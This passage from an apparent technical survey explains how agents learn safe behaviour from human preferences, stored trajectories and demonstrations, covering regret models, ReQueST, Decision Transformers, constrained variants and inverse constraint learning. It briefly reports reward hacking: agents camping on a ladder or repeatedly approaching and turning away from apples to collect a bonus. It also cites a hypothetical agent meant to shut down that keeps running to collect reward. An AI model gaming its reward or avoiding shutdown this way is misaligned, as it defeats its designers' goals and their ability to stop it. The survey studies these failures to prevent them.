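The method runs three processes at once. The agent acts and learns from rewards that a second network, the reward model, predicts. A person sees pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls them equal or declines to compare them. The reward model then adjusts its predictions to fit the answers. If r̂ is the predicted reward and σ<sup>1</sup> and σ<sup>2</sup> are the two clips, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

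$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t,a^2_t)}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which works like chess ratings. Only the difference between the two sums matters, and a larger difference makes the answer more certain.

The formula works well when a clip shows the accident. Suppose a fall in the corridor has a reward of −10 and every other step has a reward of 0. A clip that ends in a fall then sums to −10, a clip without one sums to 0, and the formula gives a 99.995% chance that people prefer the clip without the fall. Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten is random, because people make mistakes even when the choice is obvious. Under that assumption, the chance drops to about 95%.

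Each comparison took a person three to five seconds, and each task required between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. People judged less than 1% of what the agent did. Comparing clips was nearly as fast as comparing single states and much more useful for training the agent.

Rare accidents are harder to learn from. If one clip in a thousand shows a fall, about 998 of every 1,000 random pairs include no fall. Learning about danger then depends on how people compare clips in which nothing has gone wrong yet.

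### Two clips without a fall

In the slippery corridor, turning back on square 4 fails one time in five. One clip ends on square 2, and another ends on square 4, one step from the ice. Neither shows a fall, so the rewards in each sum to 0 and the formula predicts an even split. Most people would probably prefer the first clip because the walker in the second may be about to fall. The reward model can fit their answers only by lowering the reward for something in the second clip, most likely the arrival on square 4.

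Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give an example where the formula gives the wrong clip the higher score. In one clip, a car speeds toward a brick wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the other, a car avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher sum of rewards because the scrape has a negative reward and the crash hasn't happened yet.

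They call the sum of rewards within a clip its *partial return*, and they propose that people instead judge how far a clip departs from the best possible behaviour. The *regret* of a clip is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[\,V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\,\big]$$

Each term is the return that the agent gives up, on average, by taking action a<sub>t</sub> instead of the best action. (The previous section used "regret" for losses over a whole learning process.) The probability of preferring the first clip becomes

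$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(\text{regret}(\sigma^1)-\text{regret}(\sigma^2)\big)}$$

The table applies both measures to four clips from the slippery corridor. With a fall costing 10, square 4 has a value of −2.

| Squares visited | Partial return | Value of the last state | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| 3, 4, 3, 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
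| 3, 4, 5, drop | −10 | 0 | 10 |

The regret model predicts that people will prefer the first clip to the second 88% of the time. The walker in the third clip steps onto square 4 and gets away safely, but the clip has a regret of 2 because another action would have been better on average. In the last clip, stepping onto square 4 adds 2 points of regret and walking on adds 8. The slide adds none, since no action on the ice would have helped. Regret therefore penalizes only the steps where the walker had a better option, whereas frequent violation labels like those in TraCeS would penalize the slide.

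This works only if people judge decisions rather than luck. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either, depending on their training and on how the question is asked. The model also assumes that people recognise the best behaviour.

### What people chose in a delivery game

To test the two models, Knox and colleagues recruited people online and taught them a game in which a van crosses a 10-by-10 grid. Most steps subtract a point or two. Reaching the destination adds 50 points, hitting a sheep subtracts 50, and either ends the episode. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After exclusions, 1,812 answers from 50 people remained.

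The researchers scored each model by its average negative log-probability for the answers people gave, where lower is better. Guessing scores 0.69, partial return scored 0.62 and regret scored 0.57. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 50%, 54% and 57% for the actual answer, so regret fitted better than partial return, but neither model predicted individual answers well. More direct evidence comes from pairs with the same difference in partial return, where people's answers still depended on whether the van's situation had improved or worsened by the end of the clip.

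With about 20 to 90 answers, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial-return model, and with about 180 or more, both always did. However, the partial-return model relied on a second batch of comparisons that the researchers had collected specifically to improve it, and without that batch it did worse than random driving. A practical drawback of the regret model is that it uses the values V* and Q*, which change whenever the estimated reward changes, so Knox and colleagues had to approximate them during training.

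The study shows that people look beyond the end of a clip, but it provides less evidence about hidden dangers. The researchers excluded anyone who preferred a clip of hitting a sheep, which they took as a sign of misunderstanding or inattention. The game also had no dead ends, since the best option from every square was to drive to the destination. The study therefore didn't test whether people notice when escape has become impossible.

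### When a fear becomes a reward

A reward model that marks down square 4 is a problem because a reward and a value play different roles. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) proves that a learner can confuse the two completely. Suppose people compare single steps from the same state and take into account what they expect to happen next, while the learner assumes that they only add up rewards. With unlimited answers that link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value.

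The effect can keep an agent away from a place it should pass through. Suppose turning back always works, a fall costs 4, and square 4 has a side door that leads to a goal worth 1. People have watched unskilled walkers, half of whom take the door while the other half walk on and fall. They put the value of reaching square 4 at

$$0.5\times 1 + 0.5\times(-4) = -1.5$$

If the learner stores this number as a reward, a skilled agent that walks to square 4 and takes the door collects −1.5 + 1 = −0.5. It gets more reward by staying away, although the trip is worth 1 and involves no risk for an agent that always takes the door. A value estimate would rise as the agent became more skilled, but a fixed reward keeps the penalty even when the reason for it has gone.

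Marklund and colleagues study the opposite error, in which a step toward a goal receives too much reward. In their example, an agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. To reach a goal worth 20, it has to pass through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, and afterwards it returns to the common state. If an attempt to leave the common state succeeds one time in a hundred, the best policy earns about 0.19 per step. Now suppose the learned reward for the intermediate state is 1 instead of −1. Under the learned reward, staying in that state earns 1 per step, while repeatedly going on to the goal earns about 0.21. The agent therefore stays in the intermediate state, where its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible average.

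The theorem applies only to this small example, but similar behaviour has occurred in practice. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues expect this problem when the agent can't reach the real goal often but can easily remain in a promising state on the way to it. They suggest that an agent meant to shut down could get rewards for steps toward shutdown and keep running to collect more of them.

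### Why the confusion is sometimes harmless

Many systems work well when trained as if people judged clips by partial return, even though people don't seem to. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. If people judge by regret and the reward model can score each action separately, the model learns the optimal advantage, Q* − V*, instead of the reward. Using this advantage as a reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

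In the slippery corridor, the advantage is −2 for stepping from square 3 to square 4, −8 for walking on, and 0 for turning back. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0, so the penalty applies to the bad choice and not to the square. A learner that scores only states can't make this distinction.

The result depends on learning the advantage exactly, which comparisons don't guarantee. Subtracting 1 from the reward of every step lowers the partial return of every three-step clip by 3, so the predicted answers don't change. But in the corridor, only a fall ends the walk, so an agent that loses a point at every step does best by going over the edge. If every step instead earns a small positive reward, an agent may avoid ending an episode even when finishing is the goal.

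In 1,080 simulated runs, Knox and colleagues compared two ways of using the learned advantage, either as a reward or to choose the action with the highest advantage directly. The two approaches performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of those, the bias toward or against ending the episode predicted which did better. The researchers recommend that clips include steps after the episode ends, with a true reward of 0. This reduced the bias but did not remove it.

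### Separating goals from expectations

A learner can also estimate the reward and people's expectations separately. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, assume that people score a clip by its *bootstrapped return*, which adds the value of the last state to the rewards in the clip:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T)$$

Here V is what the person expects to follow, even if that expectation is wrong. Suppose someone wrongly believes that square 2 is icy. A learner that knows the corridor and assumes that people judge by regret may conclude that the person dislikes square 2 for its own sake. With a separate V, the learner can attribute the dislike to a belief about what happens next.

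Marklund and Van Roy tested this with two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 5-by-5 grid. One wrongly believed that the robot could leave through a wall and reappear on the other side. The learner recovered the same reward from both, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It learned faster from clips that ended in the same state, because V then cancels out, so only clips that end in different states can show which places people fear. An agent could use V as a warning about those places, but it would be only as reliable as the person's understanding of the environment.

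*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) points out that the value of the starting state cancels in the regret model when two clips share a start. It also notes that regret and partial return agree if both clips end in terminal states and actions have predictable results. A clip that shows an accident to its end therefore causes less confusion than one that stops just before the accident. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a model between partial return and regret, which assumes that people can extrapolate from a clip but doesn't need all the assumptions of the regret model.

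### Asking about things that haven't happened

If every clip shows something the agent really did, the agent has to go near the ice before anyone can object. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, avoid this by showing people imagined trajectories. Their method, ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization), first learns a model of the environment from recorded behaviour. It then searches for trajectories that would be useful to ask about:

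$$\tau_{\text{query}} = \arg\max_{\tau}\; J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

J(τ) measures how useful a trajectory is, p(τ) is its probability under the learned model, and λ determines how realistic it has to be. ReQueST uses four versions of J. One selects trajectories on which several copies of the reward model disagree, and another selects those unlike anything labelled so far. A third maximises predicted reward, which can reveal behaviour that the model wrongly rates as good. The fourth minimises predicted reward, which produces examples of danger. The person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, the reward model learns from the labels, and the cycle repeats. Reddy and colleagues used these labels for simplicity, but comparisons would also work. Once the person is satisfied, an agent uses the two models to plan its actions.

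In one test, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding a trap. It trained in the corner near the goal and then started from the opposite corner, near the trap. ReQueST learned to recognise 100% of the unsafe states without visiting any while it learned the reward, and the final agent never entered the trap. Methods that used feedback only on real trajectories recognised none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

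The test strongly favoured ReQueST because agents that trained near the goal rarely came across the trap. A program supplied the labels, and ReQueST could get a label for any position on the map, even one the agent couldn't have reached. "Unsafe" meant inside the trap, so the labels described the failure set, and the planner had to find any dead ends. In a car-racing game, ReQueST worked best when its imagined trajectories had to be physically possible.

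Reddy and colleagues trained the environment model on data from random exploration, which may itself enter unsafe states. They argue that the model can be reused for many later tasks, so the exploration doesn't have to be repeated for each one. They also suggest safe demonstrations or records of past failures as other sources of data.

### Apples near a cliff

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) used human data throughout. The agent saw a three-dimensional arena through a camera and had to collect three apples without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors, told not to fall, spent 160 hours exploring the arena. This produced about 15,000 trajectories, from which a network learned to predict the next camera images. For the reward model, contractors spent only 10 more hours watching 700 imagined clips and drawing a curve for each to show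 how well the agent was doing at every moment.

Rahtz and colleagues compared ReQueST with a standard agent that learned from the true rewards. The standard agent fell more than 900 times before it learned to avoid the edge. ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, depending on the size of the arena, and all the falls before deployment were the contractors' mistakes. But the ReQueST agent collected only two of the three apples on average, while the standard agent collected all three. An agent that moved at random collected one and fell in about half of its episodes.

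Since the contractors sometimes fell, the environment model's training data included real accidents. Rahtz and colleagues therefore repeated the whole process without the trajectories that contained accidents, and the agent was about as safe as before. A likely reason is that contractors had to give the lowest possible score as soon as the agent came too close to the edge, even if it was also near an apple. The reward model could therefore learn to penalize getting too close to the edge without any examples of falls.

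Like the penalty that caused trouble on square 4, this one is for what might happen next, but here the researchers used it deliberately. It made sense because they cared more about falls than about missed apples. It would work badly if the only route to an apple ran along the edge.

The rewards for apples caused the opposite problem. The contractors' curves rose as the agent approached an apple, so the best policy would have been to stand beside one and never eat it. Rahtz and colleagues added a bonus of 100 whenever the predicted reward was high and then suddenly dropped, as it does when an apple disappears. The agent sometimes triggered the bonus by walking up to an apple and turning sharply away, and it could then look back and do it again.

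The approach works only when states look dangerous before the harm occurs. Rahtz and colleagues describe a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor as a case with almost no intermediate stage between a secure grip and a broken cup. People also have to recognise the danger, but the contractors judged only how close the agent was to the edge, not whether it could still stop.

*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) calls ReQueST the closest earlier method, but contrasts its own approach with ReQueST's repeated cycle of generating clips, collecting feedback and retraining. The 2026 method also has people justify their preferences. In principle, a justification could show whether someone disliked what happened in a clip or feared what would come next, which a preference alone can't show.

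Errors in the environment model are a separate problem. If the model wrongly shows a walker crossing the ice unharmed, a person may label the walk as good even though they know that falls are bad. Rahtz and colleagues found that the images their model generated sometimes became a jumble of colours, and the model wasn't accurate enough to check an agent's safety before deployment. *RENEW* (2026) aims to use human preferences to correct errors in the environment model that an agent exploits.

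## Policies trained directly on stored trajectories

Most of the methods so far use recorded trajectories to estimate a value, reward or cost, then look for a policy that does well by that estimate. A more direct approach is to train the policy on the trajectories themselves, much as developers train a language model on text. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) showed that such a policy can compete with bootstrapping methods.

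### Requesting a return

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, predicts the next item in a sequence. The Decision Transformer's sequence has three items per step: the return-to-go, the state and the action. The *return-to-go* is the undiscounted return from that step onward in the recorded trajectory. The network takes the most recent steps as input (30 or 50 in the Atari experiments) and learns to predict the action the recorded agent took.

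In the original corridor, a walk over the edge has a return-to-go of −1 on every square, and a walk that turns back for good at square 4 has a return-to-go of 0. The network therefore learns to step right on square 4 when given −1 and left when given 0. A single recorded fall labels all five squares, as in Monte Carlo learning.

At run time, the user picks a target return and enters it as the first return-to-go. After each action, the program subtracts the reward from the target, and the network uses the result to choose the next action. An agent on square 4 turns back if the target is 0 and walks onto the ice if it is −1.

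Chen and colleagues compared the Decision Transformer with CQL, a bootstrapping method that lowers its value estimates for actions missing from the log. On nine datasets of simulated running and hopping, the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 and CQL 63.9, where 100 is expert level. The Decision Transformer was competitive on three of four Atari games, but on the fourth, Qbert, it scored 15.4 to CQL's 104.2. When data was plentiful, copying the actions in the best-scoring part of the log could match or beat other offline methods, so some of these tasks may need little more than good examples.

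According to *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the achieved return follows the target return up to about the best return in the log, then drops sharply for higher targets.

### Joining halves of different trajectories

Suppose a log contains walks from two entrances, North and South. Half of the walkers from North go to a junction and the rest stay where they are. At the junction, everyone from North takes an exit with no reward, so all their returns are 0. Everyone from South goes to the same junction, takes the other exit and collects a reward of 1.

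An agent that starts at North could get a return of 1 by joining the first half of a northern walk to the second half of a southern one, which is called *stitching*. But no recorded walk from North returned 1, so the network has no example to follow when given that target. With a target of 0, it reaches the junction half the time and then takes the useless exit. A bootstrapping learner gives the junction a value of 1 and passes that value back to North. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar example to show that the failure to stitch can persist even with unlimited data.

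A policy may need to join the first half of one recorded trajectory to the second half of another, which is called stitching. In a safety problem, that second half may be an escape from danger. A network that reads the whole history can do even worse at stitching than one that reads only the current state. For example, if every recorded trajectory that came from the north took the wrong exit, the network may learn to take that exit whenever it comes from the north. In a navigation test by Brandfonbrener and colleagues that required stitching, a simple network that saw only the current state did almost as well as the bootstrapping methods, while the Decision Transformer failed completely. When they added trajectories that led away from the goal, the simple network failed too, and one of the two bootstrapping methods struggled.

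Another test placed a goal worth 1 per step inside a larger "ring of fire" that subtracted 1 per step. The log came from random movement, so trajectories that reached the goal had usually spent more steps in the ring than at the goal, and few if any had a positive total. Neither return-conditioned method learned to achieve a positive return. The log showed where the fire and the goal were, but it lacked a whole trajectory that handled both well.

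On standard benchmarks, bootstrapping methods did better than the Decision Transformer on most datasets, especially in mazes where the agent had to combine routes. The Decision Transformer did better on a task with only 25 human demonstrations of a robot hand turning a pen, but the bootstrapping methods caught up when there were 5,000 trajectories for the same task.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls stitching "the central limitation" of Decision Transformers. One variant it covers, the Q-learning Decision Transformer, replaces the recorded returns with learned values, which reintroduces the value estimates that the original design avoided. However, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that none of the usual value-based techniques creates evidence about outcomes missing from the data.

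### Copying the lucky ones

A more serious problem for safety is that a good outcome may have been luck. Suppose an agent makes one choice. The risky action pays 1 with probability 0.9 and −10 otherwise, and the safe action always pays 0.8. With unlimited data, a return-conditioned policy chooses action a in state s with probability

$$\pi(a\mid s,g)=\beta(a\mid s)\,\frac{P_\beta(g\mid s,a)}{P_\beta(g\mid s)}$$

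where g is the target return, β is the policy that produced the log, and P<sub>β</sub> gives the probability of the return g under that policy. If the log contains both actions equally often, a target of 1 gives

$$\pi(\text{risky}\mid g=1)=0.5\times\frac{0.9}{0.45}=1$$

When the target return is 1, the network always copies the risky action, because the safe action never returned exactly 1. The risky action's expected return is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.1. The log contains the disasters, but their return is −10, so the network uses them only when the target is −10. More data doesn't help. A learner that averages returns would choose the safe action, because it would value that action at 0.8 and the risky one at −0.1.

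A target of 0.8 would fix this case, if the user knew to ask for it. But sometimes no target works. In an example based on one from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, a good action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, a bad one gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.1, and both give 0 otherwise. If the recorded agents chose the good action only 10% of the time, the log contains equally many successes from each action. A policy given a target of 1 then chooses each action half the time, and one given a target of 0 almost always chooses the bad action.

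Brandfonbrener and colleagues also prove when the method does work. For rewards between 0 and 1, they show that

$$\text{target return}-\text{expected return}\;\le\;\epsilon\Big(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\Big)H^2$$

Here H is the number of steps, and ε is the largest probability that an action has an unusual result. From every starting state, at least a share α of the logged trajectories must achieve the target, and the target must fall by the amount of each reward received. If each action always has the same result, ε is 0 and the agent achieves any target found in the log.

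With H = 10, ε = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the shortfall is at most 1.2 out of a maximum return of 10. If only one trajectory in a thousand achieves the target, the limit rises to about 100, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the maximum return. Rare targets also require a lot of data. In one fully predictable example, the learner needs around 10<sup>H/2</sup> trajectories to discover the better first action, or ten billion for a task with 20 steps.

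### Averaging out the luck

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, prove that a return-conditioned policy can reliably achieve a target only if that target carries no information about the environment's random outcomes. A recorded return usually carries such information, so their method, ESPER, uses three stages to replace the recorded return with an average.

In ESPER's first stage, a network sorts the trajectories into clusters. The cluster label has to help predict the agent's actions, but it must not help a second network predict what the environment does next. A cluster containing only trajectories in which a gamble succeeded would reveal the gamble's outcome, so training discourages such clusters. In the second stage, ESPER calculates the average return of each cluster. In the third, it trains a Decision Transformer with these averages in place of the individual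 returns.

In the example above, the risky trajectories form one cluster with an average of −0.1, and the safe ones form another with an average of 0.8. The highest available target is now 0.8, and it leads to the safe action.

The table lists each method's best result on three tasks, where 1 is the highest expected score. The gambling task has one action that always gives a reward of 1 and two that give random rewards. In Connect Four, the opponent plays partly at random, and 2048 is a puzzle game with random new tiles.

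| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Paster and colleagues note that most standard benchmarks are predictable or nearly so, which hides the problem. Their fix also depends on having enough data. If the risky cluster has only ten trajectories, there is a 35% chance that none of them contains the disaster. In that case, the cluster's average is 1 and the agent gambles again. A value-based learner trained on the same ten trajectories would make the same mistake.

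### Adding a target for cost

The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) gives the network a target cost-to-go as well as a target return. The cost-to-go is the total cost from the current step to the end of the trajectory. With a target return of 80 and a target cost of 10, the agent should collect 80 points with a cost of at most 10. The user can change the cost limit without retraining, unlike with methods that train for one fixed limit.

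The extra input was not enough to make the agent safe. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) explain in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the return and cost targets can conflict. If the best recorded return with a cost of at most 10 is 70, the network cannot reach a return of 90 within that limit, and may exceed the limit to get closer.

CDT therefore adds relabelled trajectories to the log. For example, it labels a copy of a safe trajectory that has a return of 70 with a return of 90 and a cost of 10. The network learns from such copies to give up return and stay within the limit. CDT also chooses actions with some randomness, which training rewards it for keeping.

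Liu and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks with cars, drones and four-legged robots. In the table, a cost of 1 equals the permitted limit. BCQ-Lag, BEAR-Lag and CPQ are value-based methods.

| Method | Average reward | Average cost | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 83.0 | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
| Copying safe trajectories only | 71.0 | 0.39 | 5 of 5 |
| Decision Transformer with a cost target | 86.4 | 4.42 | 0 of 5 |
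| BCQ-Lag | 79.5 | 2.67 | 0 of 5 |
| BEAR-Lag | 59.4 | 1.20 | 2 of 5 |
| CPQ | 75.9 | 2.84 | 3 of 5 |

Without the relabelled trajectories, CDT's average cost rose to 1.54. Without random actions it rose to 4.55, almost entirely because of one task.

A cost target doesn't solve the luck problem. Suppose the risky action succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise causes harm with a cost of 1. Given a target return of 1 and a target cost of 0, the network copies the trajectories in which the risky action succeeded, so it causes harm one time in ten. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that "lucky" trajectories can distort their relabelling, and they filter out rare outliers, but this doesn't remove gambles that usually succeed, because their successes aren't rare.

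*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the formula of Brandfonbrener and colleagues to two targets. The share α now counts only trajectories that match both the target return and the target cost, so it can be very small even when each target is common by itself. Bai and colleagues also object that the network learns to match the cost target, although a cost limit is only a maximum. Their method gives more weight to good trajectories, adds an adjustable cost penalty and uses value estimates, as the Q-learning variant does.

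### Sorting trajectories into good and bad

Another approach uses no targets and trains the policy to imitate good trajectories and avoid bad ones. Gong, Kumar and Varakantham (2024) call their version TraC in *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification*. It first selects two groups of trajectories. The desirable group contains those that stay within the cost limit and have the highest returns. The undesirable group contains those that exceed the limit, along with the safe ones that have the lowest returns.

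TraC trains a reference policy π<sub>ref</sub> to copy the whole log, then adjusts a second policy π by scoring each trajectory:

$$\psi(\tau)=\sum_t \gamma^t\,\alpha\,\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

In this formula, α is a fixed scale factor. If the new policy is twice as likely as the reference to take each of three recorded actions, and α and γ are 1, the score is log 8. The logistic function converts this score into a probability of 8/9 that the trajectory is desirable. Training raises this probability for desirable trajectories and lowers it for undesirable ones. The score follows the regret model of Knox and colleagues, where each term represents an action's advantage.

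This lowers the probability of every action in a bad trajectory, including the harmless ones. As with RLSF, the effects on harmless steps partly cancel because those steps also occur in good walks, while the step onto the ice occurs only in bad ones.

The sorting can still favor luck. In the gambling example, the lucky gambles have the highest returns among the safe trajectories, while trajectories that took the reliable 0.8 may count as undesirable. The disasters count against the risky action, but every unsafe trajectory has the same weight, whether it slightly exceeded the limit or ended in catastrophe.

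*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced DSRL, a collection of logs with a reward and a cost for every step. Gong and colleagues tested TraC on 38 DSRL tasks. Each entry below shows the average reward, then the average cost relative to the limit.

| Group of tasks | TraC | CDT | Copying safe trajectories | BCQ-Lag | CPQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGym | 0.40 / 0.92 | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.50 / 3.29 | 0.27 / 2.79 |
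| BulletGym | 0.61 / 0.52 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.74 / 3.11 | 0.33 / 1.12 |
| MetaDrive (driving) | 0.53 / 0.55 | 0.42 / 0.80 | 0.18 / 0.58 | 0.54 / 2.05 | −0.06 / 0.06 |

On average, TraC stayed within the limit in all three groups and earned more reward than simply copying safe trajectories. However, *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that the limits in these tests range from 10 to 80 per episode. The benchmark is a poor test of avoiding a single irreversible disaster because an agent can pass with dozens of violations.

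A further experiment on three tasks compared desirable and undesirable trajectories as training data. Training only on undesirable ones led to very low rewards and sometimes very high costs, because the policy had no examples of what to do instead. Training only on desirable ones worked fairly well, and training on both worked best.

### Fifty bad examples and no rewards

TraC needs the total reward and cost of every trajectory. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) uses no rewards or costs, only 50 trajectories known to be bad and 200 unlabelled ones, some good and some bad.

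An unlabelled trajectory may be bad, so comparing it with a known bad one can mislead the learner. SafeMIL therefore compares groups of trajectories. If a quarter of the unlabelled trajectories are good, a random group of eight contains at least one good trajectory with probability 1 − 0.75<sup>8</sup>, or about 90%. SafeMIL trains a network to assign a cost to each step so that the average total cost per trajectory is higher in known bad groups than in unlabelled ones. It then trains a policy to copy the unlabelled trajectories, giving much more weight to those with a low estimated cost.

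Across six tasks, the method's median safety result was 3.7 times better than the best competing method's. It was the safest on all three speed-limit tasks and on one of three navigation tasks, but a competing method was safer on another. The researchers built the data from trajectories in the highest and lowest quarters by cost, which makes good and bad behaviour easier to tell apart than in an ordinary log.

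In one speed-limit task, SafeMIL worked about as well with single-step segments as with segments of five or ten steps. Speeding is visible in a single step, so this task probably didn't require the learner to connect an early mistake with later harm. A follow-up, *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026), estimates how likely behaviour is to belong to the bad set and uses this estimate as the cost in a constrained problem.

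### The latest comparison with value-based methods

Ni, You and colleagues (2026), in *CORMA*, compared sequence models with value-based methods on ten simulated tasks with two or three limits each, such as avoiding collisions and driving neither too fast nor too slowly. A version of CDT adapted to several limits broke at least one limit on nine tasks. CCAC, which learns value estimates and can adapt to different limits, met all the limits on seven tasks, and BCQ-Lag did so on one. CDT had outperformed value-based methods in earlier comparisons, but it did not outperform the newer ones.

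CORMA, the researchers' own sequence model, met all the limits on all ten tasks, with an average reward of 85.0 against 83.4 for CCAC. The margins were often small, and the costs are again only averages. The tasks also run in fairly predictable physics simulators, the kind Paster and colleagues warn about.

CORMA sets the target return itself rather than leaving it to the user. For each limit, a separate network trained on low-cost trajectories with relatively high returns predicts a realistic target, and CORMA combines these predictions before choosing an action. Without this step, it met all the limits on only four of the ten tasks.

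## Inferring constraints from safe demonstrations

SafeMIL needed 50 trajectories known to be bad. Often no such trajectories are available, because the records come from people who did the job properly. A learner can still infer where the danger is from safe trajectories, as long as it is given those people's goal.

Suppose the coin worth 2 is back on the ice, and a fall has no reward of its own. An expert often walks as far as square 4 but always turns back without taking the coin. A learner that knew only the rewards would take it. Since the expert gave up 2 points, something on the way to the coin or just beyond it is probably forbidden.

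*Inverse constraint learning* turns this reasoning into an algorithm. Given safe demonstrations and a known reward function, it looks for the constraint that explains why the expert earned less reward than was possible. It grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward function itself from demonstrations.

### The route nobody took

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that people usually choose trajectories with high rewards but not always the best one. Under a constraint C, the probability of an allowed trajectory ξ with total reward R(ξ) is

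$$P(\xi\mid C)=\frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)},\qquad Z(C)=\sum_{\xi'\ \text{allowed by}\ C}e^{R(\xi')}$$

Forbidding a trajectory removes its term from Z(C), which makes the remaining trajectories more probable. The most likely constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability without ruling out any demonstration.

Suppose three routes to a goal take 2, 4 and 6 minutes, and each minute has a reward of −1. Without a constraint, the formula gives the short route a probability of 87%, the middle one 12% and the long one under 2%. But everyone in the demonstrations takes the middle route. Forbidding the short route raises the probability of each demonstration from 12% to 88%. Forbidding only the long route raises it from 11.7% to 11.9%, so the demonstrations provide almost no evidence about whether the long route is safe.

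Forbidding both routes raises the probability to 100%. An unrestricted search will always end up banning everything that nobody happened to do. Scobee and Sastry therefore add constraints one at a time, each on a single state, action or feature, and stop when the next one would hardly improve the fit. In the example, with a suitable stopping point, the method bans the short route and leaves the long one open, even if the long one is dangerous.

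The same thing happened in their test on a 9-by-9 grid. The method missed a real ban on diagonal moves up and to the left, because agents heading for the bottom right corner had no reason to make such moves. In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. After learning the reward from people crossing the same space when it was empty, the method correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle, but it missed some of the obstacle's cells and wrongly flagged three others.

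### A game between a policy and a constraint

Adding up trajectories in this way works for small grids but not for a robot with many joints. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) uses a game that works with neural networks and ordinary reinforcement learning. One player chooses a policy and the other chooses a constraint. Let J(π, f) be the expected total of f along the trajectories of policy π, and let π<sub>E</sub> be the expert's policy. Each round has two steps.

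1. Train the policy with the highest reward that costs no more than the expert's under the current constraint c<sub>i</sub>:

$$\pi_i=\arg\max_{\pi}\,J(\pi,r)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi,c_i)\le J(\pi_E,c_i)$$

2. Find the constraint that best separates the policies trained so far from the expert, by making them as costly as possible in comparison:

$$c_{i+1}=\arg\max_{c}\,\sum_{j\le i}\big[J(\pi_j,c)-J(\pi_E,c)\big]$$

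(The second formula leaves out a term that keeps the constraint from changing too abruptly between rounds.)

In the corridor, the first constraint can be zero everywhere, so a learner following the first policy walks onto the ice, takes the coin and falls. The expert never visited square 5 or the drop, so the next constraint penalizes both, and the next policy keeps the learner off the ice. Because the early policies don't avoid the danger, the learner needs a simulator or some other harmless place to practise.

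Kim and colleagues prove that at least one round produces a constraint under which a trained policy earns at least as much reward as the expert and violates the true constraint by at most a small amount, which shrinks with more rounds. The proof assumes that the true constraint is among the candidates. Even then, the learner may not find it, because two constraints that differ only where the expert never goes fit the demonstrations equally well.

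### Why several tasks help

An expert who always walks from the entrance to the left-hand door never visits the right half of the room. A constraint that forbids the right half fits those demonstrations, but one demonstration of walking to the right-hand door rules it out. Kim and colleagues therefore train one policy per task and look for a single constraint that all the policies must respect. This assumes that the constraint and the way the environment works are the same in every task.

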